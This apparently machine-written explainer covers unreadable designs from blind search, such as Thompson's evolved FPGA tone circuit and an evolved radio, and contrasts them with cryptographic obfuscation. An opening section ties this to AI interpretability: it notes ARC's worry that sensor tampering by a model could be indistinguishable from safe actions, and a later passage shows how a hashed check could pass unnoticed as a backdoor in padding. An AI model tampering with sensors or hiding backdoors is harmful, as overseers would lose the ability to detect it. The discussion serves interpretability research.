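# Unreadable designs from blind search: evolved circuits, bloated genetic programs and genomes

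## What separates a messy design from an obfuscated one?

In evolution, candidates change at random, those that do well leave more copies than the rest, and the process repeats. Engineers have simulated this process for decades, with computer programs or electronic circuits as the candidates and a scoring routine in place of survival. Natural and simulated evolution both produce many designs that work well but baffle the people who take them apart. Examples include circuits evolved on real chips, evolved programs, and the systems of genes and control regions that govern a living cell.

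A messy design may be redundant, entangled or oddly built, but a patient reader can still analyze it, and the effort grows only moderately with the design's size. If a design is obfuscated, no efficient reader can work out how it works or what it will do, even with the complete design in hand. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, stresses that reverse engineering an obfuscated program should be infeasible and not merely cumbersome, like reading a securely encrypted message without the key.

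AI safety researchers ask this question because training a neural network also produces working mechanisms that nobody designed, and they want to know whether anyone can explain why a network behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center's post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes the bad case, in which no efficient method can distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that tamper with the sensors. Even perfectly labelled examples would not then teach a detector the difference.

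### How blind search works

Blind search varies candidates without foresight and keeps those that score well, with no designer who understands the result. A typical run on a computer starts with about a hundred random candidates. The computer tries each one on some test inputs and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers and makes small random changes, called mutations, to the copies. Often it also combines parts of two parents to make new candidates, which is called crossover. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the best candidate may do the job. In nature, fitness is reproductive success rather than a computed score.

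Variation alters the genotype (the DNA, the text of a program, or the memory bits that configure a chip), but selection acts on the phenotype, the part or behaviour that the genotype produces. Suppose the task is to evolve a circuit that computes AND, whose output is 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Two inputs allow four cases, and fitness is the number of cases the circuit gets right, from 0 to 4. A circuit that gets all four right scores 4 whether it has one gate or ninety. A mutation that adds a useless gate to a perfect circuit is therefore neutral, meaning that it leaves fitness unchanged, and selection does not act against it.

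Nothing in the loop rewards legibility either, unless the experimenter adds it to the score. A human engineer has reasons to keep a design readable, since colleagues must check it and somebody will have to repair it later. Blind search makes no effort to keep designs readable, and even human programmers find it hard. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) observe in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs" and that programmers must work hard to keep their code out of it.

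### Four ways of being hard to read

The simplest obstacle is bulk, because much of the design does nothing and the reader has to find the part that works. Evolved programs are notorious for this, and specialists use the term "bloat" for growth in a program's size without a matching gain in fitness.

Entanglement is more serious. Human engineers divide a problem into modules so that they can think about one at a time, but blind search doesn't need modules. One component may serve several functions, and a single function may depend on components scattered across the whole design. How hard such a design is to read depends on how its components interact. A laboratory could test all 4,950 pairs of components in a 100-component design, but not all of its roughly 10^30 subsets. The design is messy but readable if most effects come from components acting alone or in pairs. If its behaviour instead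 depends on large combinations with no pattern to them, reading it could in principle take almost as much work as breaking a cipher.

Other designs are hard to understand because the reader's description of them leaves out physical properties that matter. A digital circuit diagram represents a chip in ones and zeros and omits heat, stray capacitance and the exact delay of each gate. Engineers call such unintended physical properties parasitic effects. Blind search on a real chip can produce circuits that rely on them, and a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell two tones apart worked less well on a second chip of the same model. To understand such a design, the reader needs a fuller physical description and the measurements to go with it.

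Concealment is a different kind of problem from bulk, entanglement and omitted detail. A reader can have an accurate drawing of a design with tidy modules and no idle parts, and still be unable to extract the one fact that matters in any reasonable time. Most evolved designs have the other three problems together, but it is much less clear whether concealment ever occurs without somebody intending it. Asking that question properly requires a definition of concealment.

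### What cryptographers mean by obfuscation

Cryptographers have wanted concealment for practical purposes, such as selling a program without giving away the method inside it. Barak and colleagues, who first presented their paper in 2001, define an obfuscator O as a procedure that takes a circuit C and returns a new circuit O(C). The new circuit must compute the same function, and its size may exceed the original's by no more than a polynomial factor. The demanding part of the definition is the "virtual black box" property: whatever an efficient reader can work out from the code, somebody could have worked out just by running the circuit on inputs of their choice. Formally, for every efficient reader A there must be an efficient simulator S such that

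|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|)

Here S^C means that S is given the size of C and can query it, but has no access to its internals. The bound ε must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the size of C. Barak gives the example of a program that contains a credit card number. Obfuscation should hide the number if it is in a comment in the code, but cannot hide it if the program prints it whenever the input is 0, because anyone who runs the program on that input will see it.

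The 2001 paper proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. The proof relies on the fact that one program can be the input to another. It uses two secret random strings, a and b, each k bits long. Program C outputs b on input a, and zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only query C and D will almost certainly see nothing but zeros, because a useful query would require guessing a secret string from 2^k possibilities. Someone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed C to D and get a 1. If C were replaced with a program that always outputs zeros, D would almost certainly return 0, so the code reveals something that queries do not. Barak and colleagues complete the proof by combining the two programs into one and, for circuits, adding some cryptographic techniques.

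This result gives readers of code only limited reassurance. It shows that some programs must leak information however they are obfuscated, but many others might not. Barak and colleagues themselves call their counterexample somewhat contrived.

The same paper proposed a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient reader should be able to tell which of them was the original after obfuscation. With unlimited computing time, an obfuscator can achieve this by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and behaviour, so that both become the same text. Doing it efficiently is harder, and a first candidate construction appeared in 2013. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) recounts that every earlier construction needed new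 hardness assumptions postulated for the purpose, and that cryptanalysts broke several of them.

Jain, Lin and Sahai rely on four older assumptions. The first two are that nobody can efficiently tell noisy linear equations from random numbers, whether every equation has a small error or a few equations have large ones. The third is that a very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. The fourth concerns the algebraic groups used in much of public-key cryptography. If all four hold in a sufficiently strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation exists for every polynomial-size circuit.

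The notion is stronger than it sounds, because Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient obfuscator of this type hides the difference between two circuits about as well as any other obfuscator could, if the circuits are first padded to a suitable size. It also takes enormous computing resources. Barak cites a 2014 implementation that turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into a 31-gigabyte file. The requirements have changed since then, but in June 2026 the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin still conceded that a secure and usable version was out of reach, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*.

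In an earlier essay, Barak describes the usual cycle of home-made obfuscation, in which somebody builds an obfuscator without a precise definition of security, an industry adopts it, and somebody else breaks it. An inscrutable appearance is therefore weak evidence that a design is infeasible to read, so we should hesitate to call an evolved design obfuscated just because its first few readers gave up.

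### One function, three programs

A toy example makes the difference concrete. Here are three programs:

```
1.  x AND y
2.  (x AND y) OR (x AND NOT x) OR (y AND NOT y)
3.  accept s if H(s) = v
```

The first is AND, written plainly. The second, a small example of a messy design, computes the same function with two extra terms that are always false, because no input is 1 and 0 at once.

Program 3 is more like AND than it looks. AND accepts exactly one of its four possible inputs, the one in which both bits are 1. Cryptographers call any function that accepts exactly one input a point function. One could write a point function on 128 bits as a long AND with a NOT in front of every bit that has to be 0, but then anybody could read the accepted input from the code. Program 3 does the same job but stores only v, the hash of the accepted input. The hash function H is one-way, meaning it is easy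 to compute and infeasible to invert. Computers commonly check passwords this way. Hashing doesn't hide a two-bit input, because a reader can try all four cases, but 128 bits give about 3.4 × 10^38 cases, which is too many to try.

H must be more than one-way, because a one-way function can still reveal, say, the first bit of its input, as Wee (2005) points out in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*. Wee's construction starts from a very strong one-way permutation π, which shuffles the n-bit strings. It draws 3n random strings and stores one bit for each: the dot product, modulo 2, of the first string with s, of the second with π(s), of the third with π(π(s)), and so on. The program checks a guess by recomputing all 3n bits from it, and a given wrong guess passes with probability 1 in 2^(3n).

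Wee proves that the stored bits satisfy a slightly relaxed virtual black-box property. The proof assumes that no efficient attacker can invert π much better than by guessing. This is a strong assumption, and Wee declines to argue that it is reasonable. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because obfuscated point functions could not exist if anybody found a way to decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1 that was noticeably faster than exhaustive search. The claim that nobody can read program 3 therefore depends on an unproven assumption, as most claims in cryptography do.

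Program 3 hides little besides the input it accepts. A reader can see how it works and can predict that it will reject almost any given input. But Wee's proof implies that, for all but a small number of secrets, an efficient reader cannot tell the stored bits from random ones. Since random bits would most likely match no input, such a reader cannot tell whether the program ever accepts anything.

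### Telling the two apart

Four tests help to place a real design, and the toy programs show how far one can trust each of them.

To prune a design, a reader deletes a part, runs the design again, and leaves the part out if nothing has changed. Two deletions turn program 2 into program 1. But pruning program 3 could mislead a reader into replacing the whole program with one that always rejects, and no input that anyone is likely to try would expose the mistake. Someone planting a backdoor could attach program 3 to program 2 as another OR term, where it would look like padding. Deciding whether an arbitrary term is always false is a version of the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient general solution. Contradictions like x AND NOT x are easy to spot, but larger ones may not be.

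One way to tell a messy design from an obfuscated one is to check whether local interventions have intelligible effects. In program 2, holding the term (x AND y) at 0 stops the output from changing, while holding either of the other terms at 0 has no effect. Each result shows the reader something about what the term does. In program 3, changing one bit of v alters no output that anybody will observe. Changing one bit of a guess flips about half the bits of a good hash, so the reader can't tell a nearly correct guess from a wildly wrong one and can't use the result to improve the next guess.

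Another test is how quickly the work of reading a design grows with its size. Doubling the simple padding in program 2 about doubles the work, while adding a single bit to the secret in program 3 doubles the search. This test comes closest to the definitions, but it needs a family of designs of increasing size, and evolved designs often come one at a time. A single fixed design can show how much work reading takes, but not how that work grows. Barak and colleagues make the corresponding point that the notion of obfuscation becomes trivial if one treats the size of programs as constant.

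One test is whether a reader can predict the design's behaviour on untested inputs. These inputs must include rare cases, because on random inputs a reader who always answers "reject" will score almost perfectly on program 3. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a calculation that shows how much understanding helps with rare cases. Suppose an output occurs only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its frequency by running random inputs would take roughly 10^18 runs, but a reader who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, in about three million runs, and multiply them.

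However, failing this last test does not prove concealment. Barak gives a short program that prints "Hello world!" only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Every line is easy to read, but when Barak published the program, no mathematician could say whether it would ever print anything.

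## How did Thompson's evolved circuit work, and what did analysis recover?

Adrian Thompson's tone circuit is the best-known circuit produced by blind search. Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported it at a conference in 1996. In 1999 he and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained most of how it worked. Popular accounts often present the circuit as a machine that nobody understands, which was fair before that analysis.

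### The chip and the task

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip of small logic cells. Rewritable memory bits determine what each cell computes and how the cells connect, so loading different bits produces a different circuit. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a pre-release Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 × 64 cells, and confined the search to a 10 × 10 corner.

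Each cell connects to its four neighbours and contains a function unit. The unit can compute any Boolean function of two inputs or act as a multiplexer, which uses one signal to select which of two others to pass on. In each direction, the cell sends either the function unit's output or a signal received from another neighbour, so it can act as a gate and a wire at the same time.

The corner was configured by 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, and these bits were the genotype. No setting could damage the chip, because its internal connections all run one way and two outputs can never be connected to each other, so the computer could load random bits without checking them.

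The two tones were square waves, voltages that flip between high and low, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz. The output was supposed to hold steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could easily tell the tones apart by counting the ticks in each wave. Thompson provided no clock, and no external resistors or capacitors, which could also have timed the input. A cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1,000 and every 100 microseconds. The cells would have to measure periods at least 20,000 times longer than their own delays, which many people thought could not be done.

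### Scoring and breeding

The computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. To test a string, it reset the chip, loaded the bits, and played the resulting circuit ten half-second tones, five of each frequency in random order. An integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each tone. The fitness formula compares the two sets of readings:

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i_t over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of i_t over the 10 kHz tones) |

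Here i_t is the integrator's reading for tone t, and the constants are k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. A circuit scores higher the more its average output voltage differs between the two tones. Either tone can give the higher voltage, because the formula takes the absolute value.

The computer copied the best circuit of each generation unchanged into the next. It filled the other 49 places with offspring of parents chosen at random with a bias towards high scorers, so that the fittest circuit had on average twice as many offspring as the median one. It applied crossover with a probability of 0.7, cutting two parent strings at the same point and swapping the pieces. It also flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

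The search was blind, but the score took a good deal of human thought. Its two constants differ by less than 1 percent, and Thompson tuned them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. When he gave both the same value, small errors in the integration gave these useless circuits a slight advantage, and the search never got past them. Earlier experiments had failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a logical 1, so slight improvements didn't raise a circuit's score.

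Each test took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks. Thompson worked on something else in the meantime.

### From a constant voltage to a working circuit

Thompson kept an oscilloscope connected to the output and photographed the best circuit's behaviour at intervals. It developed roughly as follows:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 V | constant 5 V |
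| 220 | copy of the input | copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional low pulses | copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steady 5 V | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, irregular | mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 V | 5 V |

At generation 3,500 the output still had rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Another thousand generations made no visible difference, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

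Evolution took a route that a human engineer would hardly have taken. The circuit's fairly neat response to the 1 kHz tone at generation 1,100 had disappeared by generation 1,400. Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the two tones swapped outputs, which the fitness formula allows.

By generation 220, the high part of the output had a ripple faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, and Thompson thought the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to any digital designer. His explanation is that the gates were not doing logic. A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally ends up at one extreme or the other. Digital designers follow rules that give every gate time to get there before its inputs change again. The most important rule is that feedback, where a gate's output loops back to affect its own input, is allowed only at fixed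 moments, usually on the tick of a clock. The experiment did not enforce this rule, so feedback loops could run continuously and gates could hover between 0 and 1.

### Finding the cells that matter

The final circuit had many feedback paths and no visible modules. Thompson first traced every path through wires and function units to the output, and dropped any cell that wasn't on one of these paths. He treated every input to a function unit as a possible influence, even if the logic function ignored it, because nobody knew exactly how these gates would behave in unclocked loops. This step removed about half of the cells.

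Tracing paths shows which cells could affect the output, but not which ones do. To find the cells that do, Thompson wrote a program that clamped cells by forcing their function units to output a constant 0 or 1. The program clamped a random cell to a random value and ran a longer fitness test than the ones used during evolution. If the score dropped, it released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped. It repeated this with other cells until it could clamp no more without lowering the score.

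This worked except in the top-left corner. The effect of clamping any one of several cells there was too small for the test to detect, but the damage was obvious once the program had clamped them all. Thompson finished the job by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a new clamp had introduced a rare spike.

The working circuit had just 32 cells. Thompson suggests that the search may have favored a small circuit. Searches like this one tend to accumulate circuits that most mutations don't harm, and a circuit with fewer working cells has fewer places where a mutation can do harm.

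Surprisingly, clamping some of the cells that the path tracing had ruled out harmed the circuit's performance, even though no chain of connections led from their function units to the output. These cells, which Thompson shaded grey in his diagram, became the most famous part of the experiment. He concluded that they must affect their immediate neighbours through something other than the normal wiring, perhaps the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

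Most of the grey cells mattered only slightly. Clamping one in the top-left corner added some unwanted pulses to the output, or a short delay before the output responded to a change in tone. But two live signals passed through the grey cell at the bottom right, and clamping that cell's function unit badly degraded the circuit, even though the unit's own output wasn't connected to anything.

### Correcting the popular story

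Popular accounts have exaggerated the grey cells' effect. Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997), in New Scientist, described 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no route to the output, and reported that the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected these five. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) added the two numbers to get 37 cells and claimed that disabling any one of the five stopped the circuit from telling the tones apart. Thompson's paper gives 32 cells for the whole working circuit, and reports that only one grey cell severely impaired the circuit when disabled.

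The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the laboratory had gone through during evolution. It didn't fail abruptly outside that range, although Davidson wrote that it worked only within it. At a chip temperature of 31.2 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts for input frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies the output flickered, spending more time low as the frequency fell. Both test tones were well outside this band.

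Heating or cooling the chip moved this whole band of frequencies up or down. Thompson heated it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When the chip was hot, the output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts a small fraction of the time, and when it was cold, the output for the low tone rose to 5 volts a small fraction of the time. This is about what one would expect, because the circuit could keep time only with its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all vary with temperature.

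To test whether the circuit worked only on the exact piece of silicon where it evolved, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect fitness there without further evolution, and after 100 more generations the population was performing perfectly again. When Thompson moved this population back to the original region, its best member again lost some fitness, but another worked perfectly.

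Thompson and Layzell report that the circuit performed worse on the second chip, but they give no figure. Damn Interesting is therefore roughly right that it did not work reliably on other chips, though readers could easily take this to mean that it did not work at all. Thompson already planned to evolve one circuit on about ten chips at once. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* later repeated the tone experiment on current hardware.

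### Taking the circuit apart

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson that the feedback loops probably produced delayed copies of the signal, which interfered with the original in a way that distinguished the two tones. "But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works," he added. The 1999 analysis showed that his guess was wrong.

Thompson and Layzell re-examined the circuit because fitness tests, which have to be short, couldn't show whether it would keep working. Even a simple system with feedback can behave well for a long time and then suddenly change, so a circuit could pass every five-second test and fail a week later. They also recognized that an evolved circuit might not divide into parts with separate jobs, which is what most people look for when they try to understand a machine. They therefore asked narrower questions, mainly about the circuit's long-term reliability.

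They listed tactics for analysing such circuits. An analyst can change the input, the temperature or the supply voltage, replace parts of the circuit, and probe signals inside it, although a probe may disturb what it measures. Mathematical analysis may work on part of the circuit even if the whole is intractable. Simulating the circuit, or rebuilding it from other components, helps to show which physical details matter. Chips of this type draw more power while their internal voltages are changing, so a power meter shows when the circuit is active. A radio receiver can sometimes pick up fast signals inside it. Because the circuit evolved, an analyst can also study the ancestor that first showed the behaviour, before later mutations refined it, or compare slightly different versions in the final population.

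They first treated the circuit as if it were digital, because its output seemed to jump between high and low even at intermediate frequencies. This suggested that a description in ones and zeros might capture some of its behaviour. They drew the working cells as a diagram of logic gates and divided it into three parts, A, B and C.

The diagram had several unclocked loops, which break the rules of digital design. But it also had many gates like AND and OR, where one input can fix the output regardless of the others, as a 0 does at an AND gate. When the circuit's input was high, this happened in one gate after another until every loop in parts A and B was broken. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in those parts had settled to fixed values, which they held until the input went low again.

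Part C contains a multiplexer whose output feeds back into one of its own inputs. This loop inverts the signal an even number of times, so the signal returns unchanged after about 9 nanoseconds. While part B is in its fixed state, the multiplexer selects this feedback, and the loop most naturally settles at a constant value. The whole circuit's output comes from this loop.

Thompson and Layzell then found that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. They tried single pulses, which the circuit had never received during evolution. After one short high pulse, the output went high, and more short pulses left it there. A single long pulse returned it to low. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference, as long as the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after each pulse.

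The circuit measured how long the input stayed high in each cycle, rather than frequency as such. The input stays high for 500 microseconds per cycle in the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in the 10 kHz tone. The output settled at the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse.

Every gate was static for nearly the whole of a pulse. A purely digital circuit in the same state after 50 microseconds as after 500 has no record of how much time has passed, yet this circuit's output depended on it.

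### Looking for the hidden timer

Thompson and Layzell tested whether anything in the circuit was active during a pulse, and detected no activity. The circuit's power consumption dropped to the resting level during a pulse. They also routed many of the internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Sometimes this altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, but they were able to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling the pulses apart, and saw no activity during a pulse. Because glitches in the loops might have been too short to show up at the pin, they designed a small glitch detector by hand and configured it into two cells of the chip. It found no glitches in any of the loops.

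A simulation couldn't tell the tones apart either, even when they varied the delays and parasitic capacitances extensively, but it did confirm that the gates should settle within a few tens of nanoseconds. They also rebuilt the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying how the FPGA builds its gates and the relative delays between them. This version didn't work either, and it too showed no activity during a pulse.

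The evolutionary record was more helpful. Thompson and Layzell found the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. They found no difference between the two circuits' logic diagrams. The mutations that made the circuit sensitive to time had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that it did not use. This was further evidence against circulating glitches, because the loops they would need were the same in both circuits.

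They found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit, which let them explain most of what happens in a cycle. While the input is high, the gates in A and B stay in fixed states, and C holds the previous output. When the input falls, the loops in A begin to oscillate again. The oscillation starts differently after a long pulse than after a short one. Parts B and C convert this difference, present in the first 100 nanoseconds, into a steady high or low output. C then mostly holds that value while the other parts continue to oscillate.

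This also explained the grey cells. The conversion depends heavily on how long signals take to travel from A to B and C, and every grey cell lies on or next to their path. When Thompson and Layzell changed these delays in their simulation of B and C, the effect resembled that of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells fine-tune a few sensitive delays, which explains the small effects Thompson had measured in the top-left corner. The bottom-right cell probably mattered so much more because two of the circuit's live signals ran through it.

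### What remained unknown

Nobody found out what physical process times the pulse. Something on the chip changes slowly while the input is high, and when A starts up again, its first oscillations depend on how far that change has gone. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circulating glitches, interference between different frequencies, the chip's own heating, and metastability, in which a gate stays between 0 and 1 for a while before settling. Their best guess was that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

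Thompson's 1996 measurements give a rough idea of how slow the process is. If the output depends on the length of the high half of each wave, the frequency limits he measured correspond to pulses of about 110 and 310 microseconds. At normal operating temperature, the unknown timer separates shorter pulses from longer ones somewhere in that range.

Thompson and Layzell did not know the physical cause, but they judged it highly unlikely that the circuit would drift into a different kind of behaviour after days or weeks, because the logic returns to a stable state within nanoseconds every time the input goes high. This stops any erratic activity in the loops many hundreds of times a second.

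This is a good argument about the logic, which is reset, but it doesn't cover the timer, which must not be reset if the circuit is to work. A single pulse is enough to set the output correctly, which suggests that the timer does not build up errors over many cycles. But if ageing changed the chip's properties, the limits of 110 and 310 microseconds could move, as they do with temperature, and nobody could predict how far without knowing the mechanism.

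### Messy or obfuscated?

Someone pruning from the diagram alone would wrongly remove the grey cells. Thompson pruned the chip itself, so he would have noticed this mistake within a few minutes of watching the oscilloscope. A reader who pruned the password program would get no such warning.

Small changes mostly had small effects, so Thompson and Layzell could tell when they were getting closer to understanding the circuit. Clamping a grey cell introduced a few stray pulses or a short delay, and warming the chip shifted the frequency limits smoothly.

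The circuit looks most like a concealed one when we try to predict its behavior. A reader with all 1,800 bits and a perfect understanding of digital logic could not have predicted that the circuit would tell the tones apart at all, and the simulation also got this wrong, even though it included estimates of the parasitic effects. But the cryptographers' definition assumes that the reader has the complete design, and the 1,800 bits are incomplete because the timer depends on some property of the silicon that they do not record. Finding that property would require better measurements of the chip, but there is no reason to think it would also require searching through an astronomical number of possibilities.

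The experiment is weakest as evidence of how the difficulty of analysis grows with circuit size. Clamping takes little work when each cell can be tested separately, but such a test can miss small effects that add up, as the top-left corner shows. A high input also happens to break every loop in parts A and B. Without that, the analysts would have had to deal with continuous feedback throughout the cycle. Even so, it took until 1999 to get this far with 32 cells. A circuit with thousands of cells and no input that breaks its loops could be much harder to read, but one small example cannot show whether the extra work would be moderate or prohibitive.

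## Does the strangeness come from the physics or from the search?

Thompson's tone circuit relied on the silicon for its unidentified timer, but its unclocked feedback loops might have evolved even on an idealized chip. Researchers cannot separate the influence of the physics from that of the search by studying one circuit, but they have run similar searches with more physical effects available, with the physics deliberately varied, and in simulations with no physics beyond their own rules.

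### A search for an oscillator finds a radio

FPGAs are hard to study because test equipment can reach only a small part of the circuit. Layzell's *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998) describes a more open alternative, a board whose electronic switches can connect plug-in components in any combination. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* describes an experiment in which Layzell used the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings up and down at a steady rate.

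The target rate was 25 kHz. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors. The score was:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f > 60 Hz

fitness = a, otherwise

Here k is a constant, a is the average size of the output signal and f is its average frequency, over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies, so their ratio rewards a steady rate. The 60 Hz limit stops a circuit from scoring on frequency for the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

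Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to improve. Layzell included the term *a* to get the search started by rewarding any strong output, even noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators with frequencies within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Each score was based on 20 samples covering just 2 milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well.

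A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The printed tracks on the board acted as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close and fell if that person touched earth, which confirmed the very high impedance. Bird and Layzell do not describe switching the computers off to see whether the signal vanished, so their evidence that the tracks acted as an aerial is stronger than their evidence that the signal came from the computers.

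Other circuits on the board depended on their surroundings too. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to 0 volts. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading them made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that this order left behind an initial condition the circuit needed, such as an electric charge.

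The real oscillators are harder to explain than the radio. Swapping the transistors for others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30 percent, and a simulation that included all the expected parasitic capacitance did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly play a part, but nobody could probe the circuitry inside them.

The radio is easy to understand once somebody suggests that it is a radio. Until then it is baffling, because the board's wiring list doesn't include the computers elsewhere in the room that produced the signal. The strangeness comes partly from the physics, which let the circuit pick up that signal, and partly from the search, which rewarded a strong output whatever its origin.

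Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could hardly discover a new kind of sensor, because the programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences the simulation includes. They know of only one earlier device that developed a new kind of sensor, which Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. It was a dish of ferrous sulphate solution in which iron threads grew between electrodes, and Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current. The threads happened to be sensitive to vibration, and Pask trained them in about half a day to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

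### Evolving on several chips at once

A circuit that relies on the quirks of one chip should score badly if the experimenter also tests it on other chips. Thompson built apparatus for such tests and described it in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, he listed seven conditions that affected the tone circuit: temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging, nearby electronics, output load, and position on the chip. He then let the final population of the tone experiment continue evolving on five FPGAs held at the extremes of these conditions. A degree of robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

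Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, tested circuits under the same range of conditions and gave them an optional 6 MHz clock signal, which the resulting circuit used. According to Gordon and Bentley, this circuit behaved in an ordinary digital simulator exactly as it did on the chip, whereas the original tone circuit had failed in simulation. A reader could therefore predict the new circuit's behavior without measuring the silicon.

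The new circuit was still odd. In simulation, it produced many transients, brief signals that come and go before the gates settle. Thompson interpreted this to mean that evolution can find circuits that obey digital logic but fall outside the designs people consider.

Thompson and Layzell both varied the conditions and provided a clock, so their experiment cannot show which change made the difference. The clock alone could easily have been enough, since a circuit that can count ticks doesn't need a slow physical process to keep time.

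### Attempts on modern chips

Experiments of this kind nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series. Manufacturers no longer publish what each configuration bit does, and researchers cannot sensibly evolve the bits without knowing what they do. Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser then reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used that format in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) to evolve unclocked circuits in 96 of the chip's logic blocks.

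Whitley and colleagues first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. It ran at 9.37 MHz on the slowest and 9.91 MHz on the fastest, a difference of about 6 percent. So hand-designed circuits, like evolved ones, can behave differently from chip to chip. Any unclocked circuit whose output depends on gate delays will vary to some degree.

They then evolved an oscillator of their own. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and fitness was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target and n the count. The best circuit reached the target after about 75 generations. Its output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and every recovery from a dip counted as a pulse. The measured frequency also deviated from the target by as much as 100 Hz. As with the radio, part of the oddity comes from the score, which counted pulses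 regardless of their spacing.

The circuit produced no measurable output on two other chips, and on a third it ran at roughly 30 kHz with a different waveform. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts. The output recovered when the chip cooled. Thompson's circuit had deteriorated much more gradually, though he also heated it less.

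The tone discriminator itself has now evolved on an iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes how Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto the new one. Their system reconfigures the chip over 130 times as often as earlier systems did, a large gain given that Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each circuit. Thompson's result evidently did not depend on one discontinued chip. Nor does a search need logic gates. *Evolution in Materio* reports a discriminator for tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz that evolved in a physical material, although some attempts failed.

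### Strange circuits in idealized worlds

A simulated circuit cannot pick up a radio signal unless somebody has programmed one into the simulation. Simulated evolution often produces strange designs too, which suggests that the strangeness doesn't come entirely from physics.

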